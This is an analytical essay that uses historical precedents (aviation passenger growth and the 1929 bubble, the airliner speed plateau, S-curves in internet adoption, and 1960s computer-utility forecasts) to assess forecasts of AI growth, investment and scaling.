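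In February 1934 the Roosevelt administration cancelled the airlines' domestic mail contracts over the way the Post Office had awarded them in 1930, which created something like an experiment on how important mail was to the airlines. The Army flew the mail until June. Airlines flew 16 percent fewer miles that year, but they lost less than 2 percent of their passengers, and the total distance passengers traveled rose by 18 percent. By then passengers had become a second group of customers for the airlines. In 1939 domestic airlines earned $34.8 million from passengers and $18.5 million from mail, according to Barger.

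Aviation provided no more than 2.3 percent of passenger transport in the fifteen years after the Kelly Act, according to *The 1920s Business and the Economy*.

### Extrapolating from 1929

Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 1929 had extended the growth of the previous three years. Passenger numbers had gone from 5,782 to 165,263, a factor of 28.6, so the yearly factor is the cube root of 28.6, or about 3.06. The forecast for t years after 1929 is then

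y(t) = 165,263 · 3.06^t

This corresponds to a doubling every 7.4 months, close to the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the time horizons of AI models between 2019 and 2025.

| Year | Extrapolated passengers | Actual passengers | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 505,000 | 385,910 | 1.3 |
| 1931 | 1.5 million | 457,753 | 3.4 |
| 1932 | 4.7 million | 504,575 | 9.4 |
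| 1933 | 14 million | 546,235 | 26 |
| 1934 | 44 million | 537,637 | 82 |
| 1935 | 135 million | 908,185 | 149 |

The forecast for 1935 comes to more than one flight per person in the United States. American airlines did not reach 135 million passengers a year until the late 1960s.

The same method applied to miles flown gives 390 million miles for 1935, which is 6.6 times too high, a much smaller error than the factor of 149 for passengers. Airlines flew millions of miles with mail before they carried many people, so passenger numbers started from almost nothing and their early percentage growth was enormous. AI revenue and user numbers also started close to zero only a few years ago, and anyone extrapolating them should expect the same problem.

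A few years later, extrapolation would have erred in the other direction, giving a forecast that was too low. Passenger numbers grew by 5.5 percent a year between 1931 and 1934. At that rate they would have reached about 567,000 in 1935, but the actual figure was 60 percent higher. Forecasts over a year or two did better. According to TIME, airmen predicted in the weeks after Lindbergh's flight that American flying would double in 1927 and 1928, and airline mileage rose 2.3-fold between 1926 and 1928.

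### Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble

Airplanes and broadcast radio each had a speculative bubble, while lasers and FM radio became large businesses without one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 to explain such differences. They included technologies that had no bubble because studying only the bubbles could not show what caused them. They then tried their explanation on 30 newer technologies.

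They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely. It is uncertain who will make money from the technology, and how. Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on that one technology. A convincing story leads people to similar beliefs about the technology's future, often after a dramatic event. Many of the buyers are novices. Aviation in 1928 met all four conditions. Nobody knew whether airlines, aircraft makers or engine makers would end up with the profits, and after Lindbergh's flight investors could choose from 127 new stock offerings from airlines and aircraft companies.

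A comparison of two cities is part of the evidence for the last condition. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps, and a few rich local businessmen who knew him directly or through others financed his company. Three years later his system went on sale in London, where the stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers two weeks to pay. London had a bubble in electric lighting shares and Cleveland did not, although the technology was the same.

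Goldfarb and Kirsch rate technologies on a scale from 0 to 8, where 8 means a bubble is most likely. In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8. On their criteria, aviation and broadcast radio are among AI's closest precedents. Shares in RCA, the leading radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

One problem with using this score as a forecast is that the theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve the word "bubble" for booms and busts in which investors were fooled, and they treat an influx of novices and the presence of a story as both signs of a bubble and two of its four causes. But prices can also collapse after reasonable bets turn out badly. *The Stock Market of 1929 Revisited*, for instance, disputes the common view that share prices before the crash were a "speculative orgy". Wright Aeronautical's earnings suggest that aviation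 investors, at least, were far too hopeful.

The other problem is timing. Goldfarb and Kirsch claim only to identify conditions that make a bubble more likely, and past booms don't give a consistent date for a crash. The market crashed 29 months after Lindbergh's flight. If the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was AI's equivalent of that flight, the same interval would have put the crash in April 2025. The Nasdaq index peaked 55 months after the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. Counting 55 months from ChatGPT's launch gives June 2027, and counting from Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gives June 2031. An investor who bet on any of these dates could lose money even if AI is a bubble.

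### Whether the technology needs the bubble

Some people conclude from such histories that bubbles are great. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) describes the growing popularity of this idea and reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, contrasted harmful financial bubbles with industrial ones, which may do good. On this view, investors in AI may lose their money, but everyone else will keep what that money paid for.

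Aviation supports this idea less than it seems to. Air travel did grow after the crash, but federal mail payments, federal airways and better planes can explain much of that growth. Crediting the bubble would require showing that the money raised in 1928 and 1929 paid for things the airlines later needed and could not have financed otherwise. Some of it probably did, but the Douglas airliners that carried many of the passengers in 1935 date from the 1930s.

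A bubble can also set a technology back. After the London lighting shares fell, the gas companies encouraged Parliament to pass a law that slowed the spread of electric light. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had light.

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes several ways the AI boom could end. AI might fall short of expectations. It might work well but not earn its makers enough to justify their investment. Or a few companies might thrive while most of their rivals fail. Aviation after 1929 looks most like a mixture of the last two.

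### AI in late 2026

The condition about pure plays became easier to meet on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that day's closing price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, and by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. That implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. Goldfarb and Kirsch would expect such swings, since investors who can't compare a company with similar ones revise their estimates at every piece of news.

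Profits are also uncertain in the AI boom. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune's article cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. In September many outlets had reported annualized revenue of $70 billion, but Axios later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure counted sales through partners in full.

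Two months are too few to establish a slowdown, and revenue that triples in a year is not a sign of a failing technology. In December 2025 EconoFact could still describe income from AI software as quite limited, but that would be hard to say now.

The comparison with 1929 is a poor guide to user growth. The airlines of 1929 carried one passenger for every 740 Americans, so their traffic could grow many hundreds of times. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, a number that can rise at most sevenfold in a world of about 8.3 billion people. Growth already seems to be slowing. In October 2025, Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million. The latest total is only about 50 percent higher, even though it covers all of OpenAI's products. OpenAI earns $50 billion a year, or about $42 for each weekly user. Most of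 its future growth will have to come from raising that figure, chiefly by selling more to businesses, and the history of airline passengers is little help in predicting whether it can.

AI investment is also larger relative to the economy. By 1929 investors had put $750 million into aviation, about 0.7 percent of a year's American output. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency expected $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. That is about 3 percent of a year's world output. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a past total for one country and the other is a worldwide projection. But a bust in AI investment would probably do more damage to the wider economy than the aviation bust did.

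AI investors are arguably safer than aviation investors were in 1929. The largest AI companies have enormous numbers of paying customers, and much of the money for construction comes from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which earn large profits from other businesses. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning, a bubble is less likely to form around diversified companies. The 1929 crash also brought down nearly all shares, so part of aviation's losses came from a collapse that had little to do with airplanes.

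I find the case for the technology's safety harder to assess.

The airlines kept growing after the crash partly because the government continued to pay them. AI has no comparable customer, and investors cover about half of OpenAI's costs. If investors stopped, the company would have to raise prices, limit free use or spend less on new models. People would still have the existing models, including open-weight ones that others can run, so use would not necessarily fall. But anyone who forecasts that AI will keep growing through a crash has to identify who would pay for the growth.

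### Electric utilities as a rival comparison

The electric companies of the 1920s, which Startup Daily's *If you think AI is being overhyped* compares with AI, may be a better analogy than aviation. Utilities made up about 18 percent of the value of the New York Stock Exchange in September 1929, and a handful of holding companies controlled 80 percent of the electricity supply. The Dow Jones Utilities Average fell 88 percent, from 144 in 1929 to 17 in 1934. When Samuel Insull's utility empire went bankrupt in 1932, 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders lost everything.

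Electricity matches AI better than aviation does on diffusion, because about two-thirds of American homes already had it by 1930. It is also closer on concentration and on the number of people financially exposed. Startup Daily points out that many people now own AI shares through pension and index funds without knowing how much. Aviation matches AI better on profits. Utilities sold a standard product to customers who had no other supplier, and debt and layers of holding companies did much to ruin their shareholders. AI companies compete for customers who can switch within minutes, and several have yet to show that they can make money.

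The two comparisons give slightly different forecasts for the technology itself. American electricity consumption fell in the early 1930s and did not pass its 1929 level until around 1935, whereas air travel kept growing. A recession can reduce the use of a technology more when most people already use it than when hardly anyone has tried it, and in this respect AI in 2026 is closer to electricity.

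Congress also broke up companies in both industries after the crash. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 split the big electric groups into regional businesses. The Air Mail Act of 1934 barred airlines with mail contracts from sharing owners with aircraft manufacturers. It forced United Aircraft and Transport, which built planes and engines and flew the mail, to split into three companies, including Boeing and United Airlines.

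## Airliner speed and the question of when computing will level off

The airlines that survived the crash of 1929 kept gaining passengers for most of the century, but around 1958 their planes stopped getting faster. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk to web designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that computing was levelling off as airliner speed had, and that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably the same as the internet of 2014.

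### Cegłowski's argument

Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965, born around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight. When the engineer was a boy, the Junkers G 24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s flew at 333 km/h, the Boeing Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 km/h and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000 km/h. Boeing's best engineers were working on the 2707, a supersonic airliner meant to fly at about 2,900 km/h. The 747 was a stopgap that would carry freight once the 2707 arrived. Pan American had over 90,000 names on its waiting list for flights to the Moon. Anyone who had seen this progress would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014. But the Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner of 2014, looks much like the 707 and flies slightly slower.

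Cegłowski gives three reasons airliners stopped getting faster. The first is diminishing returns, since faster planes needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel. The second is harm to other people. The US Air Force flew supersonic planes over Oklahoma City for six months, and the constant booms bothered residents. The exhaust of supersonic airliners also damaged the ozone layer. The third is that existing planes were good enough, because very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

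He thought all three applied to computing. Chips had become too hot to run much faster, putting everything online had social costs, and people with a decent phone or laptop cared more about the battery and the connection than the processor. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but neither company would.

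A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs each second, clearly corresponds to an airliner's speed. The analogy is much looser for the internet because the internet has no single quantity that could level off.

### Extending the speed trend to 2014

Cegłowski does not calculate what the engineer should have expected, but his figures make it possible. Airliner speed rose from 170 km/h in 1925, when the G 24 entered service, to about 1,000 km/h in 1958, a factor of 5.9 in 33 years. The doubling time is 33 · ln 2 / ln 5.9, or about 12.9 years, so the speed in year t is

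v(t) = 170 · 2^((t − 1925) / 12.9)

| Year | Airliner | Trend (km/h) | Actual (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Junkers G 24 | 170 | 170 |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 310 | 333 |
| 1949 | Boeing Stratocruiser | 620 | 480 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,600 | 2,170 |
| 2014 | Boeing 787 | 20,000 | 900 |

The forecast for 2014 is 22 times too high, but for 18 years after 1958 the trend might have seemed to hold. Concorde flew only 17 percent below the trend line, and the Boeing 2707 would have flown above it if Congress had not ended its funding in 1971. The actual speeds mix cruising and top speeds, so the small drop from the Boeing 707 to the 787 means little.

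A forecaster who considered the purpose of flying faster could have seen that 20,000 km/h made no sense. A plane that sustained an airliner's takeoff acceleration, roughly 0.3 g, would need more than 5,000 km to reach that speed. That is nearly the distance from New York to London, so the plane would not have room to slow down.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. On a 5,600 km Atlantic crossing, ignoring fuel stops, going from 170 to 340 km/h saves more than 16 hours, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 saves less than three. The extra speed also takes more fuel, because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

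Time on the ground further reduces the benefit of flying faster. In *We need to go beyond the web*, a 2015 reply to Cegłowski, Lemire says his trips to Europe take half an hour to get to the airport, an hour and a half there and seven hours in the air. A plane twice as fast would shorten those nine hours by only 39 percent, and Lemire says he would not pay a lot more for it.

Some people blame regulation instead, because the Federal Aviation Administration essentially banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call this explanation highly oversimplified at best. The ban never applied to military aircraft, yet those have not got faster either. It also doesn't explain why airliners cruise well below the speed of sound, which they do largely to save fuel. Concorde could legally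 fly supersonic over the Atlantic, but only 14 entered airline service. However, the ban did rule out supersonic routes across the United States, which removed much of the possible market.

Engineers kept improving airliners in other ways. The average fuel consumption of new commercial jets has fallen by half since 1960, according to Contrary Research.

### Computing since 2014

Whether Cegłowski was right about computing depends on the metric.

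| Metric | 2014 | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak clock speed, fastest Intel desktop chip | 4.4 GHz | 6.2 GHz (2024) | 1.4-fold |
| Transistors, largest Nvidia processor | 7.1 billion | 208 billion (2024) | 29-fold |
| Memory, top iPhone | 1 GB | 12 GB (2025) | 12-fold |

He was right about clock speed. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.00074 GHz in 1971 and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 GHz, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate chips would have passed 600 GHz by 2024, so this extrapolation is even further off than the one for airliners. *AI as Normal Technology* attributes the halt to manufacturers' decision to stop competing on clock speed. A reader objected in a comment on the paper that physics forced the decision. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed, and engineers had offset this by making transistors smaller and lowering their voltage. In the early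 2000s the smaller transistors began to leak current even when switched off, and faster chips became too hot. Both explanations seem partly right. Heat made clock speeds harder to raise, and manufacturers could sell performance by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip instead.

Transistor counts kept growing, as Cegłowski expected them to for a while. The figures in the table imply a doubling about every two years, or every 2.6 years if the 2024 processor, which joins two pieces of silicon, counts as two chips. However, Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to levels last seen around 2005. Moore's law has therefore continued for transistor counts but ended for cost. Cegłowski was closer to the truth about cost, since he pointed out that each doubling made production more expensive.

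His forecast also holds up fairly well for consumer devices. A phone or laptop from 2014 would look ordinary today, although the parts inside have improved a great deal. The internet of 2014 is recognizable too, because people still use browsers, links and search boxes, but many of them now ask an AI model their questions. Cegłowski did not specify how much change would count against him, so it may never be clear whether his prediction for 2060 was right.

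He was most wrong about the computing power used to train AI models. He dismissed worries about advanced AI by pointing out that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons, and said that serious AI researchers called progress slow and linear. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. That is faster than the growth of mobile phone use at its peak in the 1980s (twofold a year) or genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold). At that rate, training compute would grow about a millionfold in ten years. The world's AI computing capacity has also more than tripled every year since 2022, according to estimates in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites.

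Training compute could grow so fast after clock speeds had stalled because many chips can share one calculation, whereas adding airliners doesn't shorten a flight. If better chips contribute a doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year, the remaining factor of 2.8 has to come mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer. If it all came from spending, a developer that paid $1 billion for one training run would be paying $1 trillion less than seven years later. Training compute will therefore probably stop growing this fast when nobody wants to pay for the next step, long before it reaches a physical limit, as happened with airliner speed.

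Diminishing returns apply to AI as well. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that each gain in quality seems to require exponentially more compute. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but they reduce it by the same proportion for every step, so the next step still takes many times more compute than the last one.

So at least one of Cegłowski's three causes carries over to AI, and the forecast was wrong mainly about "good enough". A faster airliner does the same job in less time, but a more capable model can do jobs that the previous one could not. Lemire made a similar objection in 2015. He agreed that most people had all the processor speed they needed, but thought that schools and health care badly needed better software and that programmers were achieving less than a tenth of what existing hardware allowed.

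### A ceiling for internet use

Forecasters who expect a plateau can also put it too low. Theodore Modis believed he had probably fitted more logistic curves to data than anyone in history. His chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* has a section titled "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". Modis (2005) had earlier applied this view to the internet in *The end of the internet rush*. He reported that 68 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Europeans and 8 percent of everyone else were online, and concluded that the boom years were over.

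His curve levelled off at about 72 percent. American internet use quickly passed that level. It now stands at around 92 percent and is still rising, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) cites figures of 2.2 percent in 1993 and 81 percent in 2012 from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

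Modis's forecast was even less accurate for poorer countries, where he expected no significant growth for a couple of decades. By the end of 2012, 2.5 billion people, or 35 percent of the world's population, were online. Even if that included every European, about a quarter of the people outside Europe and the United States must have been online, three times the share seven years earlier.

Modis wrongly assumed that the pool of potential users was fixed. In 2005 most people needed a computer to go online, and many of those without one did not want one or could not afford one. Smartphones and cheap mobile data then brought in people whom no one could have predicted from the earlier trend. The logistic shape was roughly right, since Asymco found that internet use followed such a curve in nearly every country, at different times. Ceilings are hard to estimate from early data, but Modis had plenty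 of data. If the ceiling had been 72 percent, Americans would already have been 94 percent of the way there.

Modis himself called his figure notional and accepted that later data could change the curve. Fisher and Severini think logistic curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, such as a percentage of the population, and object to fitting them to the whole history of technology. The internet forecast shows that predictions can still be far off even when the quantity has a natural maximum of 100 percent.

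### Kurzweil's successive S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Modis has spent years disputing, agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves. But he argues that when one levels off, another takes over and climbs more steeply, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. He expects that growth to continue until human and artificial intelligence merge in the mid-2040s. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

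The cascade keeps growth exponential only if new technologies keep arriving on time indefinitely and each multiplies the old ceiling by at least a similar factor. Ge and colleagues proved how growth slows when the supply runs out. They multiplied together several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Four such curves together grow at four times the rate of one until the first levels off. The rate then drops to about three times, then to two and to one, and falls to zero after the last curve levels off. The product keeps rising for a long time while its percentage growth declines.

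Aviation is a good test, because the speed record passed from propellers to jets and rockets.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 41 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1967 | North American X-15 | Rocket | 7,274 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

From 1906 to 1939 the speed record doubled about every 7.9 years. Propeller planes got very little faster after that, but with jets and rockets the record kept doubling, every 8.6 years from 1939 to 1967. Kurzweil's pattern fits those six decades well. But no crewed airplane has beaten the X-15 in the 59 years since 1967. If the record had kept doubling at its average rate, it would now be about a million km/h.

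Passenger planes stopped following the cascade of new technologies earlier. Airlines switched from propellers to jets within a few years, because jets were faster and also cheap enough to run. They never switched to rockets, a successor technology that worked but was useless to them. The X-15 rocket plane had to be dropped from a bomber in flight, carried one pilot and burned its fuel within a few minutes. Kurzweil therefore also has to assume that each new technology will be worth paying for.

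AI has already moved from one curve of improvement to the next at least once. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If he is right, AI may help create some of its own next curves, which airplanes never did.

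The same distinction helps to reconcile two 2026 reports from Stanford that appear to conflict. One finds that scaling is running into limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The other, the AI Index, states that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating, and gives the example of AI systems improving from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent on a set of software engineering problems in one year. Returns from making models bigger can shrink while capability grows by other means.

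### The speed plateau in recent AI forecasts

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor used airplane speeds and clock speeds as precedents for AI. They argued that both trends stopped suddenly, with no warning in the trend lines. They thought developers might be able to make language models a hundred times bigger, or that scaling might already have ended, and that the outcome was ultimately a business decision. Later that year news reports described problems with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many people in the industry declared scaling dead. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called that premature. They used the analogy carefully, to support the claim that growth could stop without warning, and did not try to predict when.

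A 2025 column in the San Mateo Daily Journal describes flight as one tremendous leap followed by smaller ones, notes that airliners fly about as fast as they did 65 years ago, and suggests that AI's big advance, ChatGPT, has already happened. But if ChatGPT corresponds to the Wright brothers' first flight, most of the progress is still to come, since the column puts that flight at 6.8 mph and today's jets at about 575. The analogy predicts a plateau only if ChatGPT corresponds to the Boeing 707, and the column gives no reason to think it does. It also allows that AI's jet age may still be ahead. The blog post *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* draws a similar parallel with the top speed of cars.

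Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander, accepts the speed record as a real S-curve and attacks the assumption that AI must be near the top of one. Alexander lists forecasts that called a plateau too early, including years of official projections for solar power. An engineer who understood jet engines could have worked out their limit, he says, but nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. People who treat it as a mystery should then expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is

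P(t) = 7 / (7 + t)

This gives even odds of another seven years and a 22 percent chance of less than two.

The rule has a mixed record on older cases. Americans had been going online in growing numbers for about 12 years when Modis wrote, so the rule would have given even odds that growth would continue until 2017, a much better forecast than his. In 1958, when the airliner trend was 33 years old, the rule would have put the chance of its ending within a year at 3 percent. Clock speeds had also been rising for 33 years when they stalled. These two cases don't refute the rule, since people remember these trends because they stopped, but they show that the rule gives little warning of a sudden end.

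Forecasters usually extrapolate from AI models' benchmark results, which resembles judging air travel by cruising speed. As with Lemire's trips to Europe, much of the work lies outside the part that got faster. For an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths that Naam examined were 33 times those of real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

Governments could also cause a plateau on purpose, as the United States did in 1973 when it limited the speed of civil flights over land. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Aircraft makers responded similarly when the speed race ended, by improving the aircraft they could still sell.

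## Forecasting the mainframe's future from electric power

In the 1960s many computer scientists, executives and journalists expected companies to give up their own computers and buy computing from a central supplier, as they bought electricity. They called this supplier a computer utility or information utility. Electricity was an encouraging precedent, because around 1900 most American factories that used electric power generated it themselves, and by 1930 most bought it. The forecast, which was mainly about the structure of an industry, failed in the 1980s and came partly true after 2006, so its accuracy depends on the date at which it is judged.

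### Time-sharing

A mainframe of the early 1960s filled a room, and most of its users never touched it. They handed over programs on punched cards, which operators ran in batches. The results came back hours later. Time-sharing let people work with the computer directly, from terminals that looked like typewriters. The machine spent a fraction of a second on each person's program before switching to the next, so each user seemed to have a computer to himself.

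*The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) described the time-sharing system at MIT, where Fano worked. About 180 terminals, some of them in people's homes, could dial either of two IBM computers. Each computer served up to 30 people at once and usually answered a small request within a few seconds. Users had written more than half of the system's 100 or so commands, which surprised Fano because programmers had seldom used each other's work before. Time-sharing equipment made each installation cost about 50 percent more than an ordinary one, and terminals and communications accounted for about 20 percent of the running costs.

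Companies soon sold the same service. TIME reported in the mid-1960s that General Electric (GE) charged $350 a month for 25 hours on a shared computer that cost $13,000 a month to rent outright. A small business could buy computing for $14 an hour without hiring anyone to run a machine.

### Greenberger's comparison

Martin Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, made the most careful version of the forecast. In *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), he argued that computing was as general a service as electricity. Electricity runs motors, lights and heaters, and computing could do arithmetic, edit text, control instruments and play games. Both were also reliable by then.

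He then looked for where the comparison failed. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions, and computing was getting cheaper while electricity rates had been stable for over 20 years. But a power company could sell tiny amounts of electricity at no extra cost, whereas sharing a computer among many users could make the work cost several times as much. He expected new machines to solve this problem, and listed three other qualifications.

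One difference was ease of access. Anyone could use electricity by flipping a switch, but computers were complicated, forbidding and far away. Greenberger thought access to computers was improving. He was right, but much of the improvement came from personal computers, which sat on people's desks and needed no computer utility.

Another difference was in the appliances. An electrical appliance has its function built in and only needs power, whereas a general-purpose computer did nearly all the work itself and used its terminals for little more than typing and printing. Greenberger expected special-purpose terminals to narrow this difference, and cash machines and card readers did. But he had not considered anything like the personal computer, which did its own computing, like an appliance that generates its own electricity.

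The last qualification was that electricity flows one way and every unit is the same, while computing is a dialogue that the user guides. This difference hurt the time-sharing companies badly.

An interactive session with a remote mainframe needed an open telephone line throughout, and the user noticed every delay. People with their own small computers had neither problem.

### Cards, markets and monopolies

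Greenberger predicted that shops would have simple terminals connected to a central exchange. A customer would insert a card, the exchange would check the balance and record the sale, and cash, checks and sales slips would all but disappear. This is almost exactly how a modern debit card works, but the decline of cash and checks took much longer. In 1985 the market research firm INPUT described card authorization and shop payment networks as growing businesses in *Information Services Industry Forecast, 1985-1990*, but it treated early-1970s forecasts of a "checkless society" as an embarrassment and pointed out that it had made none of them. Americans still wrote about 40 billion checks in 2000. By 2024 they used cash for only about one payment in seven. Greenberger's prediction counts as right about the technology, but its timing can't be tested because he gave no date.

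Greenberger also reported that people who knew the New York Stock Exchange well saw no reason a computer could not run all of it, including the work of the specialists who kept floor trading orderly. A St. Louis broker had proposed automating the over-the-counter market as a first step. Nasdaq began displaying that market's prices by computer in 1971, and in 2008 the New York exchange replaced its specialists with firms that rely heavily on automated trading. Brokers survived, as Greenberger suspected they might. He also thought computerized markets and credit could bring the United States close to stabilizing its economy, but the crashes of 1987 and 2008 are evidence against this.

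He did not commit to one forecast of the industry's structure. Computing, like electricity, had to be produced at the moment of use, so a utility would need enough equipment for its busiest hour. It would also need enormous programs, and he thought the waste of duplicating them might decide the matter in favor of a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the business instead, one or two very large ones would probably dominate it. These might be big computer users, computer companies or telephone companies.

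No regulated monopoly appeared, and dozens of firms sold time-sharing in the 1970s. The private version of his forecast looks much better today. Amazon and Microsoft together had about half of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google was third. Amazon started as a retailer that used a lot of computers. Fano was closer on regulation. He noted that a computer utility could use existing telephone lines, so competitors would not have to duplicate an expensive network. He also noted that their systems could connect with one another, as banks do. He expected independent firms to publish programs through a utility and collect royalties, much as software companies now sell through cloud marketplaces.

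### Grosch's law

The economic argument for large central computers relied on a rule that Herbert Grosch proposed in 1953. To do a calculation ten times as cheaply, Grosch wrote, you must do it a hundred times as fast, according to The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025). The usual form of the law is

P = k · C²

Here P is a computer's power, C is its price, and k is a constant for computers of the same period. A computer that costs twice as much has four times the power, so each calculation costs half as much.

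Suppose ten companies each need a $100,000 computer. Separate machines would cost them $1 million. One machine with ten times the power costs √10 times as much as a small one, or about $316,000, so sharing saves 68 percent. But sharing adds costs. If the equipment costs 50 percent more, and terminals and lines make up a fifth of the total, as they roughly did at MIT, the total rises to about $593,000, which is still 41 percent cheaper than separate machines. If sharing tripled the cost of the computer, it would save almost nothing.

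More generally, suppose that cost rises as power to the exponent a, and n companies with equal needs share one machine. Sharing is worthwhile if it multiplies the cost by less than

n^(1 − a)

Under Grosch's law a is 0.5, so a hundred companies could share a computer with up to a tenfold overhead before separate computers became cheaper. If a is 1, any overhead makes separate computers cheaper, however many companies share.

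The evidence for 0.5 was never very strong. Kenneth Knight's study of computers from 1944 to 1967 found a value close to 0.5 by fitting one model to many years together, but The Shape of Code reports that fits to individual years do not come close to Grosch's law. Confidence in large machines remained high, and in 1966 Lee Selwyn of MIT wrote that economies of scale were becoming more and more pronounced.

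By the 1980s researchers disagreed about whether computing still had economies of scale. Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law held among computers of similar size but not between different size groups. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale, though a critic in *ACM forum* objected that Mendelson had assumed this result. Even if Mendelson was wrong, Ein-Dor's result was enough to undermine the case for the computer utility, which depended on a mainframe being cheaper per calculation than a much smaller computer.

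Integrated circuits were the main reason for the change. When a whole processor fits on one chip, a manufacturer can spread its design cost over millions of copies, and small computers sell in far larger numbers than mainframes. Savings came from building more machines, as in Wright's law, rather than bigger ones. Grosch was unconvinced, and argued in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that a $5,000 desktop computer became expensive once its owner added disks, printers and software. This was a fair point about the 1970s, but mass production made those additions cheap too.

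### Forecasts with dates

GE projected that 75 percent of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970, while IBM expected time-sharing to make up 30 percent of the computer market, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. GE had a strong interest in the higher figure. It believed it had 40 percent of the time-sharing market, so if time-sharing became three-quarters of the computer business, GE could have 30 percent of the whole by keeping its share, at a time when none of IBM's rivals had more than 5 percent.

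The 75 percent figure was almost certainly far too high. IBM had 74 percent of the computer market in 1967, and its first time-sharing computer, the 360/67, was incompatible with the rest of the System/360 line. In May 1970 GE agreed to sell most of its computer business to Honeywell but kept its American and Canadian time-sharing division, which had never made a profit.

Other forecasts are easier to check. The revenue figures below come from INPUT's *Computer Services Industry, 1980-1985* (1980) and cover remote computing services, the nearest available category.

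| Forecast | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by TIME: time-sharing takes at least half of a $5 billion computer business | 1970 | $0.54 billion |
| Business Week: a time-sharing market of $2.5 billion | 1973 | $1.03 billion |
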